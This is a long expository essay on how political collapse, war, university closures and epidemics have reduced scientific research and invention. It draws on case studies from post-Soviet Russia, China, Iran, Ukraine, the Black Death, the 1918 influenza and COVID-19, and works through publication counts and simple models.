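It is hard to tell from publication databases what happened to Russian science in 1992, because Russian authors gave their country as the USSR until it ceased to exist, and papers they had submitted under the old name kept appearing for a year or two afterwards. The Web of Science therefore shows an eighteen-fold rise in publications from "Russia" during a severe crisis, from 1,500 in 1990 to 2,100 in 1991, 10,200 in 1992 and 27,400 in 1993.

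Joining the Soviet series to the Russian one creates the opposite error, an exaggerated decline. Russia had about two-thirds of the Soviet Union's researchers, so much of the drop where the two series meet would come from no longer counting the other fourteen republics. The safest comparison combines all fifteen successor states and treats the figures for 1991 and 1992 as unreliable.

On that basis, the Soviet Union was producing 4.6% of the world's papers when it dissolved. The fifteen countries that succeeded it together produced 2.7% in 2012 and 3.0% in 2019, when they published 58,944 papers. Russia contributed to 45,052 of these, about 2.3% of the world total.

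A falling share is compatible with a rising number of papers, because the world total was growing. If $w$ is the yearly growth of the world's literature and $N$ is the region's yearly output, then

$$\frac{N_{2012}}{N_{1991}} = \frac{2.7}{4.6}\,(1+w)^{21}$$

This is greater than 1 if $w$ is above about 2.6%, and most estimates of the growth of science are higher. If $w$ is 4%, the region published about a third more papers in 2012 than the Soviet Union had in 1991. Output fell after 1991, but it must have regained its Soviet level by 2012.

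Russia's research output took longer to start growing than that of some of its neighbours. Lithuania's output was sixteen times as large in 2019 as in 1993, and Estonia's was more than nine times as large. Banks (2010), in *Russian science in a state of ‘decline’*, reports that Russian researchers published about 127,000 papers over the previous five years. That is about 25,000 a year, no more than in 1993, although the 1993 figure includes minor items such as conference abstracts. In physics, the country's traditional strength, the number of papers fell from about 38,000 in 1999–2003 to 35,000 in 2004–2008, and its share of the world total fell from 9.7% to 7.4%.

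The growth of the 2010s began after the government started rewarding publication. In 2012 President Putin ordered that Russia's share of papers in the Web of Science should reach 2.44% by 2015. Project 5-100 then gave extra money to 21 universities to help get five of them into the world's top 100 by 2020. Scientists and universities responded partly by publishing in places that were easy to get into. In the Scopus database, the share of Russian papers in potentially predatory journals, which charge authors and check little, rose from 0.24% in 2010 to 8.41% in 2016. In the United States, Britain and Germany it stayed below 1%. Russians also published an unusually large number of conference papers. Even among the 150 or so Russian journals in the main science and social science indexes in 2019, 86% were in the lowest quarter of their field by citations.

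Some of the growth was real, though. The region's share of world output rose from 2.7% to 3.0% even when counting only articles and reviews in the three main indexes, which excludes conference papers and many of the weakest journals. This gain is small compared with the 1.9 percentage points the region had lost. It may also partly reflect more work with foreigners, since a paper by one Russian and five Germans counts as a whole Russian paper. Soviet scientists had seldom worked with foreigners, so they had produced almost all of their 4.6% share on their own.

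The incentives weakened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The company that owns the Web of Science withdrew from Russia, and the Russian government suspended its requirement to publish in foreign-indexed journals. Russia's indexed output then fell, but the fall does not measure how much the research itself changed.

If the normal rate is a constant 4.6% of world output, the delay formula implies that the region had lost roughly 7 to 11 normal years of work by 2019, depending on how quickly its share fell after 1991. This is probably too high, because China's rise reduced the share of most older scientific countries. Measured by Russian spending, with 1989 as the normal rate, the loss is about 16 years. The gap between the estimates makes sense, because the military and industrial research that lost most of its money had never produced many papers.

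### What $500 did for a scientist

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to keep Soviet science alive. To pay people quickly, his International Science Foundation used a simple rule. Any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 could apply for $500, about a year's salary. Applicants also had to declare that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had spent little of that year abroad and would spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked these declarations afterwards. The foundation paid the grants within four months of announcing them.

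The rule created a natural experiment. Two similar physicists in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992, but one qualified because she had an earlier paper from 1988, while the other's earlier paper was from 1987 and she did not qualify. If the later careers of scientists on either side of the cutoff differed on average, the grant was the most likely reason.

Not everyone who qualified applied, so Ganguli had to scale up the difference between the two groups. In her 2011 version, scientists just above the cut-off published about 0.4 more papers in 1994–97 than those just below it, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to have received a grant. If the grant caused the whole difference, its effect on each person who received it was

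$$\frac{0.4}{0.15} \approx 2.7 \text{ papers}$$

Her full regression, which also controls for career length, gives a smaller effect of 1.9 extra papers for those years, and another 2.9 for 1998–2002. Scientists just below the cut-off published 3.5 papers over the whole nine years, so a grant more than doubled the output of scientists near it. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), covers more than 28,000 grant holders and reaches the same conclusion.

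The effect was greatest in 1999–2000, six years after a payment meant to last one year. The delay makes sense because the grant affected who was still a scientist by then. Only half of the scientists just below the cut-off for a grant published anything between 1998 and 2002. A grant raised the chance of publishing in those years by about 41 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise. Nearly all of this effect was outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and grants, and $500 bought more. In Moscow the grant seems to have kept some scientists from emigrating.

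Top scientists could also receive $1,000 to share among their research teams. Team leaders who received this money published about 8% more than similar scientists who just missed out, but were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Better research may have made it easier for them to find jobs abroad.

The estimates for the $500 grant may be somewhat too high. Ganguli matched the foundation's list of names to the names on papers and found only 82% of the recipients among her authors. Some of the rest had published only in international journals, but she may have missed others because their names were spelled differently, and so counted them as having no grant. That would make the 15-point jump too small and the estimated effect of each grant too large. At worst, correcting for this would reduce the total gain from 4.8 papers to about 3.9, which is still more than double.

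### How cheaply a research community can survive

Ganguli calculates that the foundation spent only about $100 for each extra paper by scientists at the cut-off. The full cost of a paper was higher, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the training, buildings and instruments, and the grant only had to cover the scientist's time. Multiplying 4.8 papers by 28,000 recipients could overstate the total effect of the grants. Most recipients had published more than the minimum and might have stayed in science anyway, and many wrote papers together, so the same paper would be counted several times.

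The sums are still small. Giving $500 each to 28,000 scientists cost $14 million. Paying the same to every researcher and technician still working in Russian R&D in 1996 would have cost about $290 million a year. Boesman puts American government support for Russian R&D at about $1.5 billion for 1992 to 1998, most of it from NASA.

Support was this cheap because Russian wages had collapsed while prices in dollars were low. Keeping scientists in a country where a year's food and rent cost $20,000 would cost far more. The one-off grants also worked while other help was arriving. Boesman reports that foreign sources may have paid for 30 to 50% of Russian civilian basic research between 1994 and 1996. Without that later money, some of the scientists whom Soros paid to stay in 1993 would probably have left in 1995.

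The programme was also limited to basic scientists who had published recently. A mathematician can keep working on a living wage, but an engineer who designs jet engines needs a company that builds them.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

Some emigrants continued their research abroad, so other countries gained part of what Russia lost. A FREE Policy Brief (2014) that tracks Russian scientists by the addresses on their papers shows that arrivals in the United States jumped in the early 1990s and continued for several years. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how such arrivals affected the mathematicians already working there.

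Of 12,224 mathematicians identified as having been active in the Soviet Union, only 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who went to the United States were among the best. Before 1992, they had on average published ten more papers and received 66 more citations than those who stayed.

Soviet and American mathematicians had worked almost separately since the 1930s and had specialised in different subjects, so each side knew things the other did not. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet visitor about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research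 roughly tripled after 1990. Even the share going to papers from before the collapse rose to 40% above its earlier trend. By contrast, in 1914 scientists stopped citing new work from enemy countries.

The different specialisms also let Borjas and Doran test whether the newcomers affected American mathematicians, because any effect should be largest in the subjects where the Soviets were strong. They found that Americans in those subjects published less after 1992 than their earlier records predicted. These Americans were also less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing.

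The probable reason is that university posts did not increase along with the number of good mathematicians. In 1991, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in mathematics, and unemployment among new American PhDs in the subject reached 12%. The emigrants' papers roughly made up for those the Americans did not write, so the total number of papers barely changed.

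A scientist's move abroad may therefore not save the work for the world. If the emigrants' papers replaced American ones, the United States gained no papers overall, and world output fell by about as much as Russia's. This may overstate the loss. Journals have limited space, so paper counts can miss improvements in quality, and the emigrants might have written much less had they stayed in Russia without pay. Some of the displaced Americans presumably did useful work in other jobs. But the result suggests that a receiving country needs spare research posts, as well as open borders, to preserve the research of a collapsing one.

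### Airliners from 1991 to the sanctions

Industrial skills were harder to move abroad or preserve with small grants. The Soviet Union designed and built nearly all of its own airliners, roughly 150 a year at the end of the 1980s. By the late 1990s, Russian factories were finishing fewer than ten a year. They had new designs to build, the Ilyushin Il-96 and the Tupolev Tu-204, which had first flown in 1988 and 1989. But Russian airlines had little money for new aircraft and could lease used Boeings and Airbuses that burned less fuel than the older Soviet types.

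Russia's first airliner designed entirely after the Soviet collapse, the Sukhoi Superjet, flew in 2008 and began carrying passengers in 2011. Sukhoi saved time by buying many of its parts abroad. A French company made the core of the engine, and a Russian partner made the rest. Western firms supplied the flight controls, electronics and landing gear. Russia built at most a few dozen Superjets a year, well below the Soviet rate of airliner production.

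A larger airliner, the MC-21, flew in 2017 with American engines. American restrictions in 2018 cut off the foreign composite material for its wings, and its makers had to develop a Russian replacement. An MC-21 with wings made from the Russian material first flew at the end of 2021, and the makers planned to deliver the first aircraft to an airline in 2022.

After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia. Russian airlines kept flying several hundred leased Western jets, using stockpiled parts and indirect imports. The government announced that domestic factories would build about 1,000 airliners by 2030, but the industry first had to redesign its two new airliners around Russian engines and equipment. The redesigned versions did not fly until the spring of 2025, and by the end of that year the makers had postponed the first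 deliveries to 2026 or later.

Twenty years after the Soviet collapse, Russia was selling a modern airliner again, the Superjet, but it used foreign parts and had not rebuilt the companies that once supplied Soviet factories. Russia had therefore recovered the product but only part of the ability to make it, and counting finished aircraft before 2022 would not have shown the difference. The sanctions did not cause all of the later delay. Russia had kept some engine designers at work, and in 2018 it certified an engine for the MC-21, 26 years after its previous large airliner engine. It had no domestic replacement ready for the Superjet's engine, so the redesigned Superjet had to wait for one.

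## Closed universities and long wars in China, Iran and Ukraine

Russia continued to train scientists in the 1990s but awarded fewer than half as many advanced degrees as before. China stopped training them almost completely, and its universities admitted no undergraduates from 1966 to 1969 and no graduate students until 1978. Iran closed its universities for more than two years in the early 1980s, during its eight-year war with Iraq. Ukraine's universities have kept teaching since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but many Ukrainian scientists have left the country or left research.

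### How a gap in training reaches the laboratories

A country that stops training scientists loses little research at first, because its existing scientists keep working. The loss grows as they retire and nobody replaces them.

Suppose a scientific career lasts forty years, so one-fortieth of the workforce retires each year and new graduates replace them. If the universities close for ten years, the workforce shrinks by 12.5% after five years and by a quarter after ten. Once they reopen, each year's graduates only replace that year's retirees, so the workforce stays a quarter below its original size until year 40. The missing people would have begun to retire then, so the workforce starts to grow again and returns to its original size in year 50.

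The effect on output comes even later, since scientists tend to publish most in the middle of their careers. Suppose they produce half the average in their first decade of work, 1.1 times the average in their second, 1.3 times in their third and 1.1 times in their fourth. The table also shows the workforce if the yearly number of graduates would have grown by 5% a year without the closure, and returns to that path afterwards.

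| Years after the closure begins | Scientists missing | Output missing | Scientists missing, with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| 30 | 25% | 33% | 17% |

Growth in the size of year groups makes the gap larger at first, because the missing people would have been an unusually large share of the workforce. The gap then shrinks faster, because later year groups are larger still.

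Without growth, the delay formula gives a total loss of ten normal years of work, equal to the length of the closure. Only about one and a half years' worth of that work is lost in the first fifteen years, so judging the closure by its early effect on research would miss most of the damage.

### China's scientists return to work

The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies within China's institutions, interrupted scientific research and sent many scientists to farms and factories. Davidson Frame and Narin (1987), in *The growth of chinese scientific research, 1973–84*, found one Chinese paper in 1973 in the 2,300 most central journals of the Science Citation Index, 932 in 1982, and about 1,000 a year in 1983 and 1984.

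The count for 1973 exaggerates the collapse, since Chinese scientists had little contact with foreign journals. China also protected some military research. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched a satellite in April 1970, using engineers who had trained before the universities closed. *China's "Great Leap Forward" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman and Huang, 2015) acknowledges the argument that research useful to the government fared reasonably well, but concludes that the period wrecked most of the country's research community.

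Most of the 932 papers in the recovery up to 1982 must have come from people with older training who had returned to their laboratories. China brought back competitive entrance examinations in late 1977, and the students who passed them graduated only in early 1982. The levelling-off in 1983 and 1984 also makes sense if the older scientists were already back at work and few younger ones had joined them, though two years are too few to be sure.

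It is hard to say when Chinese output regained its 1965 level, because Chinese scientists had published mostly in Chinese journals that foreign databases did not cover. Only 0.28% of the Chinese articles in the Scopus database date from before 1986, according to *A Spatial Scientometric Analysis of the Publication Output of Cities Worldwide* (Csomós, 2017).

Physics allows a clearer comparison between China and the research frontier. The Beijing Electron–Positron Collider, which smashes electrons into their antimatter counterparts, produced its first collisions in October 1988. Stanford had started a machine of similar energy in 1972. In 1992 the Beijing physicists measured the mass of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, more accurately than anyone had before. China had reached the frontier in one narrow field about fifteen years after the Cultural Revolution ended. American laboratories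 had helped, and many of the collider's leading designers had trained before 1966.

### Finding the missing generation

The gap in training is visible in the ages of Chinese authors. In *Production and productivity of Chinese scientists as a function of their age*, Jin, Li and Rousseau (2003) collected 131,615 records of authors' ages, mostly first authors, from Chinese journals for 1995 to 1999. The ages had two peaks, one in the early to mid-thirties and another around 57, whereas a normal scientific workforce would be expected to have a single broad peak in middle age. There were fewer authors between the two peaks, at the ages of people who would have been students from 1966 to 1976.

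They cite two earlier surveys that also found the gap, which was wider in the second. In 1985 the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that few of the scientists responsible for 1,270 research projects were aged 36 to 40. About eight years later, a survey of 2,426 authors found a gap from ages 32 to 47. People of those ages were born between about 1946 and 1961, so they turned 18 between 1964 and 1979, which closely matches the closure. The gap was probably narrower in 1985 because few scientists under 36 would have been running projects anyway. The surveys also used different methods, so some of the widening may not be real.

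In Jin and colleagues' data, the valley moved up the age scale with the people in it. The correlation between the age curves for 1995 and 1999 is 0.59 with no shift, but rises to 0.69 when one curve is shifted by three years and 0.67 when it is shifted by four. If Chinese scientists had simply tended to publish less in their forties, the curves would have matched best with no shift.

However, we can't tell from the curves how many scientists China lost. The curves show each age's share of all papers, so a large new generation of PhDs would deepen the valley even if the middle generation had lost no one.

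Estimates of lost degrees are more useful for this. *Exploring the Impact of Interrupted Education on Earnings* (2007) finds that more than half of the people who would normally have earned a university degree could not. The rest must have found some way to study. *The Scarring Effects of College Education Deprivation during China's Cultural Revolution* finds signs that the affected generation tried to make up for lost education later in life. If just under half succeeded, the gap in the example would be about 13% of the workforce instead of 25%. The research lost would be somewhat more than half of the original ten years, because people who qualified late had shorter careers.

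Chinese men usually retired at 60, so the youngest members of the missing generation would have retired around 2021. By that measure, the age structure of Chinese science took more than forty years to return to normal after the entrance examinations resumed. The gap also affected industry. *Disruptions in Education Stunt Innovation in the Long Term*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2016. Their chief executives had a median age of 55, and many had missed college because of the Cultural Revolution. The study argues that executives who did go to college value research more.

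### How China outgrew the gap

Long before the missing generation reached retirement age, China had become one of the world's largest producers of science. Freeman and Huang report that it had 47,000 undergraduates in 1970. It had 3.8 million students in higher education of all kinds by 1990 and 30 million by 2010. In 1990 its universities awarded at most 7% as many doctorates in science and engineering as American universities did, but by 2010 they awarded about as many. By then, only the United States produced more scientific papers.

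The 5% growth in the table is slow by comparison. When each new year group is much larger than the last, the gap left by a missing one soon becomes small relative to the workforce. But the new graduates could not immediately replace experienced scientists. In 2003 the journalist David Cyranoski reported that researchers in their thirties were leading groups because China had relatively few middle-aged scientists. Many people welcomed this, since young scientists in the United States and Japan had trouble getting such posts. Others worried about giving them so much responsibility so early.

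China also had to find people to teach them. A country can't train many doctoral students without experienced supervisors, and the generation that should have supplied them had missed university. So China sent students abroad. Barely 2,000 people went between 1978 and 1982, about three-quarters of them visiting researchers. The numbers grew quickly after 2000, and by 2012, 59% of Chinese students abroad were in the United States. The government kept letting people go even after 1989, when it sent troops against protesters around Tiananmen Square and an estimated 54,000 Chinese in the United States gained the right to stay there permanently.

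Freeman and Huang argue that this openness let China reach the frontier much faster than it could have on its own. They have no similar country that stayed closed to compare China with, so they can't say how many years openness saved. But the argument is plausible, because around 1990 Chinese-born scientists working abroad were publishing more in international journals than all the scientists in China.

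Volume recovered before quality did. In 2003, no Chinese university was in the top 200 of a world ranking compiled in Shanghai. In 2014 six were, though none was in the top 100. This catch-up growth took China far beyond its 1965 position, so no single year marks its recovery from the Cultural Revolution.

### Iran's shorter closure

Iran's revolutionary government closed the universities in mid-1980 to remove political opponents and rewrite courses along Islamic lines. The universities began to reopen at the end of 1982, and most were teaching again by autumn 1983. Iraq had invaded in September 1980, and the war lasted until August 1988.

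By one account, Iran's scientific output did not return to its 1970s level until the end of the 1990s. That date is unconfirmed, and testing it would require a yearly count of Iranian papers in a fixed set of journals.

If the date is right, the closure explains little of the delay. Three missing year groups out of forty are 7.5% of the workforce, and even slow growth would have replaced them within a few years. Most of a twenty-year delay would have to come from the dismissal and emigration of professors, the cost of the war and the loss of foreign contacts. Germany's universities stayed open after 1933 but also suffered for decades, because the departments that lost their best scientists hired weaker ones.

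In 1979–80 about 51,000 Iranians were studying in the United States, more than from any other country. They could have helped Iran recover, but many stayed abroad, so some of the scientists missing from Iranian laboratories were working elsewhere. In April 1980 the United States broke off diplomatic relations and cancelled Iranians' visas, which made it harder for others to follow them or to travel back and forth. China, by contrast, had almost nobody abroad when its universities reopened, but the United States soon became its main scientific partner.

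### Ukraine after the invasion

Ukrainian science has better records than China's or Iran's, but much less time has passed. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that the number of papers from the country fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022, and from 8,709 to 7,857 at the top 100 universities.

The war had damaged 22 of those 100 universities by early 2023. Output fell no more at the damaged universities than at the others, so Ganguli and Waldinger attribute most of the decline to the loss of people. That agrees with Waldinger's results for Germany, but it is an early test, and a burned laboratory might not reduce publications until a year or two later. Ganguli and Waldinger also relied on news reports to identify damage, so they may have missed minor cases.

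Estimates of how many scientists left Ukraine differ widely. Ganguli and Waldinger found foreign addresses on the recent papers of 5.4% of 535 leading scientists. The Ukrainian ministry of science estimated that 6,000 of 60,000 researchers, or 10%, had left. In a survey for *The effects of war on Ukrainian research*, de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach (2023) found that 18.5% had left. They thought that about 7% of Ukraine's scientists would be lost even if the war stopped at that point, which implies they expected many of those abroad to return.

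One reason more have not left is martial law, which bars most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. But Ganguli and Waldinger's method of detecting emigration also misses people. Nazarovets (2024), in *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists*, examined 47 productive authors in the social sciences and humanities. All still gave a Ukrainian address, and only 11 had also given a foreign one. Nazarovets then emailed 46 of them to ask where they had worked in 2023. Of the 19 who replied, four were abroad. Nineteen replies are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that someone can emigrate and keep publishing under a Ukrainian university's name.

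In Nazarovets's fields, Ukrainian output rose every year until 2023. The number of authors with at least three papers a year grew from 22 in 2021 to 32 in 2023. He takes this as evidence of resilience, and for these subjects it probably is, since many historians and economists can work without a laboratory. Tracking the same people over time is much less informative. Of the 22 productive authors of 2021, 16 published less in 2023, while 25 of the 32 productive authors of 2023 had published less in 2021. One would expect both results from picking people in an unusually good year, with or without a war.

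### The latest Ukrainian figures

The longest series, in *The Impact of the Russo‑Ukrainian War on Ukrainian Scholarly Publishing* (Kreslova, Puljak and Sapunar, 2026), runs to 2024. Ukrainian articles fell 14.6%, from 12,475 in 2021 to 10,649 in 2024. The paper compares Ukraine with Croatia because both became independent in 1991 and rebuilt their universities after communism. Croatian output also fell, by 5.7%, from 6,934 articles to 6,540.

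The war's effect looks larger when measured against the pre-war trend. Kreslova and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's output was growing by about 605 articles a year before the invasion. Three more years of that growth would have brought it to about 14,300 in 2024, and the actual figure was 25% lower. But the same calculation puts Croatia, which was at peace, 18% below its own trend.

The pandemic probably explains much of the decline that the two countries share. *The long shadow of COVID-19* (2025) finds that scientific output rose in 2020 and 2021, even though laboratories were shut, and then fell in most Western countries in 2022 and 2023. It attributes this pattern to scientists using the lockdowns to write up work they already had, and then running out. If Ukraine had followed Croatia's path from 2021, it would have published about 10% more articles in 2024 than it did. Comparing how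 far each country fell below its own trend gives almost the same figure. One small country is a weak basis for comparison, but 10% is a better estimate of the war's effect on published articles than 15% or 25%.

The effect on research is probably larger than that. If research fell by 20% when the invasion began, and each paper appeared eighteen months after the research for it ended, the 2022 count would show no loss. The 2023 count would be down by about 7%, because only the last four months of the year would be affected, and the 2024 count would be down by the full 20%. Real delays vary, so the loss appears more gradually, but papers published in 2022 mostly describe work from before the war.

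Foreign help also keeps Ukraine's publication count up. Ukraine published more than 1,450 articles with Polish co-authors in 2024, about one in seven of its total, and each counts as a whole Ukrainian article. Journals have waived fees for Ukrainian authors as well. Nazarovets found that more than 70% of the papers in his sample had foreign co-authors both before and after the invasion. A Ukrainian scientist who contributes to a Polish project adds to the count but may be doing much less research than before.

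Kreslova and colleagues estimate that output fell immediately after the invasion by 1,232 articles in the physical sciences and 977 in the social sciences, but rose in the arts and humanities. This seems to contradict Nazarovets, who found that output in the social sciences kept rising. The most likely reason for the difference is that he used only the most selective journal indexes, which contained fewer than 400 Ukrainian papers in 2021, while Kreslova and colleagues used a much larger collection. The number of papers in less selective journals may have fallen while the number in leading journals rose.

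At least 18 Ukrainian institutions with more than 3,500 academic staff had to move after Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The number of articles with Ukrainian addresses in Luhansk fell by about 13 that year, but its growth then sped up by about five articles a year, enough to make up the drop within three years. In Crimea, articles with Ukrainian addresses almost vanished from the databases within two years, while those with Russian addresses rose sharply in the same cities. Much of that shift was only a change in the country listed, since many universities stayed where they were under a new government.

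### What the three cases have in common

| | China | Iran | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption of training | No normal college admissions for 11 years | 2 to 3 years | No general closure |
| Could scientists leave? | Hardly at all until 1978, then increasingly | Yes, and many did | Most women could, most men could not |
| Foreign partners | Almost none at first, later very important | Many before 1979, far fewer after | Many, and more since the invasion |
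| Recovery | International papers by the early 1980s, age structure around 2020 | Perhaps the late 1990s, unconfirmed | 15% below its 2021 output in 2024 |

How long universities stay closed poorly predicts how long recovery takes. China's closure lasted about four times as long as Iran's, yet its international output began to recover almost as soon as its scientists returned to work. But China started from so little output that even a modest number of papers counted as fast growth, while Iran had more to regain.

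Access to foreign universities seems to have mattered more. Foreign universities helped China train people it had too few scientists to teach, while Iran lost much of its access to them just when it needed to replace its professors. Comparing three countries with such different governments and wars can't settle the question, but the histories of China and Iran fit the idea that a missing generation does less harm when others can teach the next one.

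By that standard Ukraine is better placed than either. Its universities have kept producing graduates, and it has gained foreign partners during the war. Its missing generation may consist mainly of young people who fled and settled abroad, or who were killed or disabled before starting a career. Few of them had published anything by 2022, so their absence would barely affect the counts so far. Someone who was 18 when Russia invaded would normally reach their most productive years in the 2050s.

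## What epidemics did to research and invention

Epidemics help to show how the loss of people by itself affects research and invention. An epidemic kills people or keeps them apart, but it leaves laboratories, libraries and machines intact, and most governments and universities carry on with fewer staff. The war in Ukraine, by contrast, has both damaged universities and driven away scientists.

The three best-studied epidemics differ widely in severity. The Black Death killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3% of the world's population, and about 0.65% of Americans. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. Most of the people who died from COVID-19 were over 60, whereas the 1918 influenza killed an unusual number of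 young adults.

### Towns and workers after the Black Death

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) draws on mortality records from 274 places. An estimated 60% of people died in Venice, 45% in Verona and 80% in nearby Trento, while Milan lost relatively few. A city's size, density and trade links did not predict what share of its people died, so comparing cities with high and low mortality comes close to a natural experiment.

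Buildings and tools survived, but output fell at first because crops went unharvested and builders stopped work. In England, output per person fell by 6% in a year, so if 40% of the population died, total output fell by about 44%. Real wages there fell by about 20% over two years, before a long rise that lasted until the mid-fifteenth century.

Some cities regained their old populations quickly, mostly because people moved in from elsewhere. Barcelona took 5 years, Lübeck 10 and Venice 25. The average city took much longer. For every 10% of its people that a city lost, it was still 8.7% smaller in 1400, and *Pandemics, Places, and Populations* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) found that, on average, cities recovered within two centuries. Migration could not do the same for Europe as a whole. Plague kept returning, and in many parts of the continent the population continued to shrink until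 about 1450.

### Universities and skilled crafts

Medieval universities mainly trained men for the Church and the law, so they are an imperfect guide to research. Historians disagree about how badly the plague hurt them. *The Effect of the Black Death on English Higher Education* (Courtenay 1980) challenged the older view that the plague devastated English universities and killed scholars at the same rate as everybody else. The number of universities in Europe grew after the plague, but partly for unrelated reasons. For example, after the Church split between rival popes in 1378, French universities expelled German students loyal to Rome, which led to the founding of universities in Germany.

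Schools may have suffered for longer. In 1439 the London priest William Byngham told the king that seventy English grammar schools had closed for lack of teachers, and he founded a Cambridge college to train more. His petition came ninety years after the plague reached England, so it can't show that the plague caused the shortage, but such closures are what one would expect after losing a generation of teachers.

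The evidence on skilled crafts is better, because employers recorded wages. In Florence, real wages rose by 87% for unskilled workers between 1348 and 1350 but by only 27% for skilled ones, so the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay fell by about a third. The ratio fell across Europe. If the plague had wrecked the training of craftsmen, the ratio should have risen, because trained people would have become scarcer relative to untrained ones. It may have fallen because lower interest rates made it cheaper to invest in training, or because the training itself improved. The skilled wages are for masons, though, and demand for new buildings fell after the plague, so other crafts may have fared differently.

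Cities also replaced craftsmen by admitting outsiders. York admitted 365% more freemen (people with the right to trade there) in the year of the plague. Book production per person rose too, even before printing. But with 40% fewer people, production per person would have had to rise by two-thirds to keep the total number of new books unchanged. The total probably matters more for the progress of knowledge, since everybody can use a discovery that one person makes.

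### Did scarce labour lead to labour-saving machines?

In a popular account, the plague made Europe inventive because labour became expensive and people looked for ways to do without it. The historian David Herlihy counted the printing press among the results, since it replaced scribes.

The documented change after the Black Death was mostly in how people used land. Many landowners switched from crops to sheep, which needed fewer workers and no new inventions, and more than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim that the plague spurred invention. Europeans already had windmills, mechanical clocks and spectacles before the plague, and Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, a century after it.

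It is also unclear whether a plague makes labour-saving machines more worth inventing. Suppose a machine saves $h$ hours of work on each item, the hourly wage is $w$ and customers buy $Q$ items a year, so the machine saves $hwQ$ a year. If a plague raises wages by 50% but kills 40% of the customers, the saving is multiplied by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, and there is slightly less reason to invent the machine. Richer survivors might each buy more, which could make the saving larger than it was before the plague. Because plague deaths varied almost at random between towns, a fair test would compare the machines adopted in hard-hit and lightly hit towns. Without such a test, the main evidence that plague encouraged these inventions is that they came after it.

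### American patents and the influenza of 1918

The deadliest wave of influenza reached American cities in September 1918 and peaked within about two months. City governments closed schools, churches and theatres and banned large gatherings. According to *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022), these measures were milder than those against COVID-19, and many cities staggered business hours instead of closing businesses.

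Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, tested whether the restrictions reduced invention. They counted the successful patent applications from 50 large cities in every month from 1910 to 1926. They then compared the cities with at least 90 days of restrictions, about a third of the sample, with the rest. Their count adds up the days of three kinds of restriction (closed schools, banned gatherings and isolation of the sick), so a city that imposed all three for a month would score 90. Leaving out adjustments for seasons and regions, the comparison is:

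$$E[p_{ct}] = \exp(\alpha_c + \lambda_t + \beta\,L_c \times A_t)$$

Here $p_{ct}$ is the number of patents per inhabitant in city $c$ in month $t$. As in the earlier regressions, $\alpha_c$ covers lasting differences between cities and $\lambda_t$ covers changes common to all cities. $L_c$ is 1 for cities with long restrictions, and $A_t$ is 1 from September 1918 on. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.074, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 to 0.131. Cities with long restrictions therefore gained about 7% in patents relative to the others, or roughly two patents a month for an average city in the sample.

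Most of the gain came after the epidemic ended in April 1919. During the epidemic, the two groups did not differ measurably. Patents with several inventors rose by about 20%, and patents with one inventor rose by 6%. Berkes and colleagues suggest that a coordinated response reduced uncertainty and kept firms and teams together, but they could not test this directly with their data. School closures, the most common measure, also did little to stop inventors from meeting, and people in cities with short restrictions may have stayed at home out of fear.

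The First World War makes it hard to measure how the 1918 influenza epidemic affected invention. American patenting peaked in early 1917, shortly before the United States entered the war, and fell until late 1918. It rebounded sharply that October and November, just as influenza deaths peaked and the fighting ended. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore make it look as if the epidemic increased invention.

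Comparing cities removes the war's shared effects, but some cities had produced more for the war than others. Berkes and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within classes of technology, and the estimate barely changed. They also allowed for each city's share of residents of German descent, in case the loss of contact with German scientists had hurt some cities more.

These checks support the finding about restrictions, which makes it unlikely that a few weeks of closed schools and theatres caused lasting harm. But like the comparison of German departments, the study can't detect any loss that all places shared, so it can't show how much influenza reduced American invention overall.

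### Laboratories during COVID-19

Universities closed much more thoroughly in 2020. In *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,535 senior scientists in the United States and Europe that April, and 91% said their institution had closed to non-essential staff. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24%. Biochemists, biologists and chemists lost 30 to 40% of their research time, while mathematicians, statisticians, economists and computer scientists lost the least. AI research continued, and OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. However, Future Jobs Canada, a University of Toronto project, found a decline in AI and data-science papers by US-based authors.

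Some institutions took a long time to reopen. In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on computational biology early career researchers*, a survey published in 2025, 75% of respondents said their institution was at least partly closed in July 2020, and half of those closures were complete. A year later, only 21% said their institution was unaffected, about the same share as in 2020, though more closures were partial. Only 75 people answered the question about 2021.

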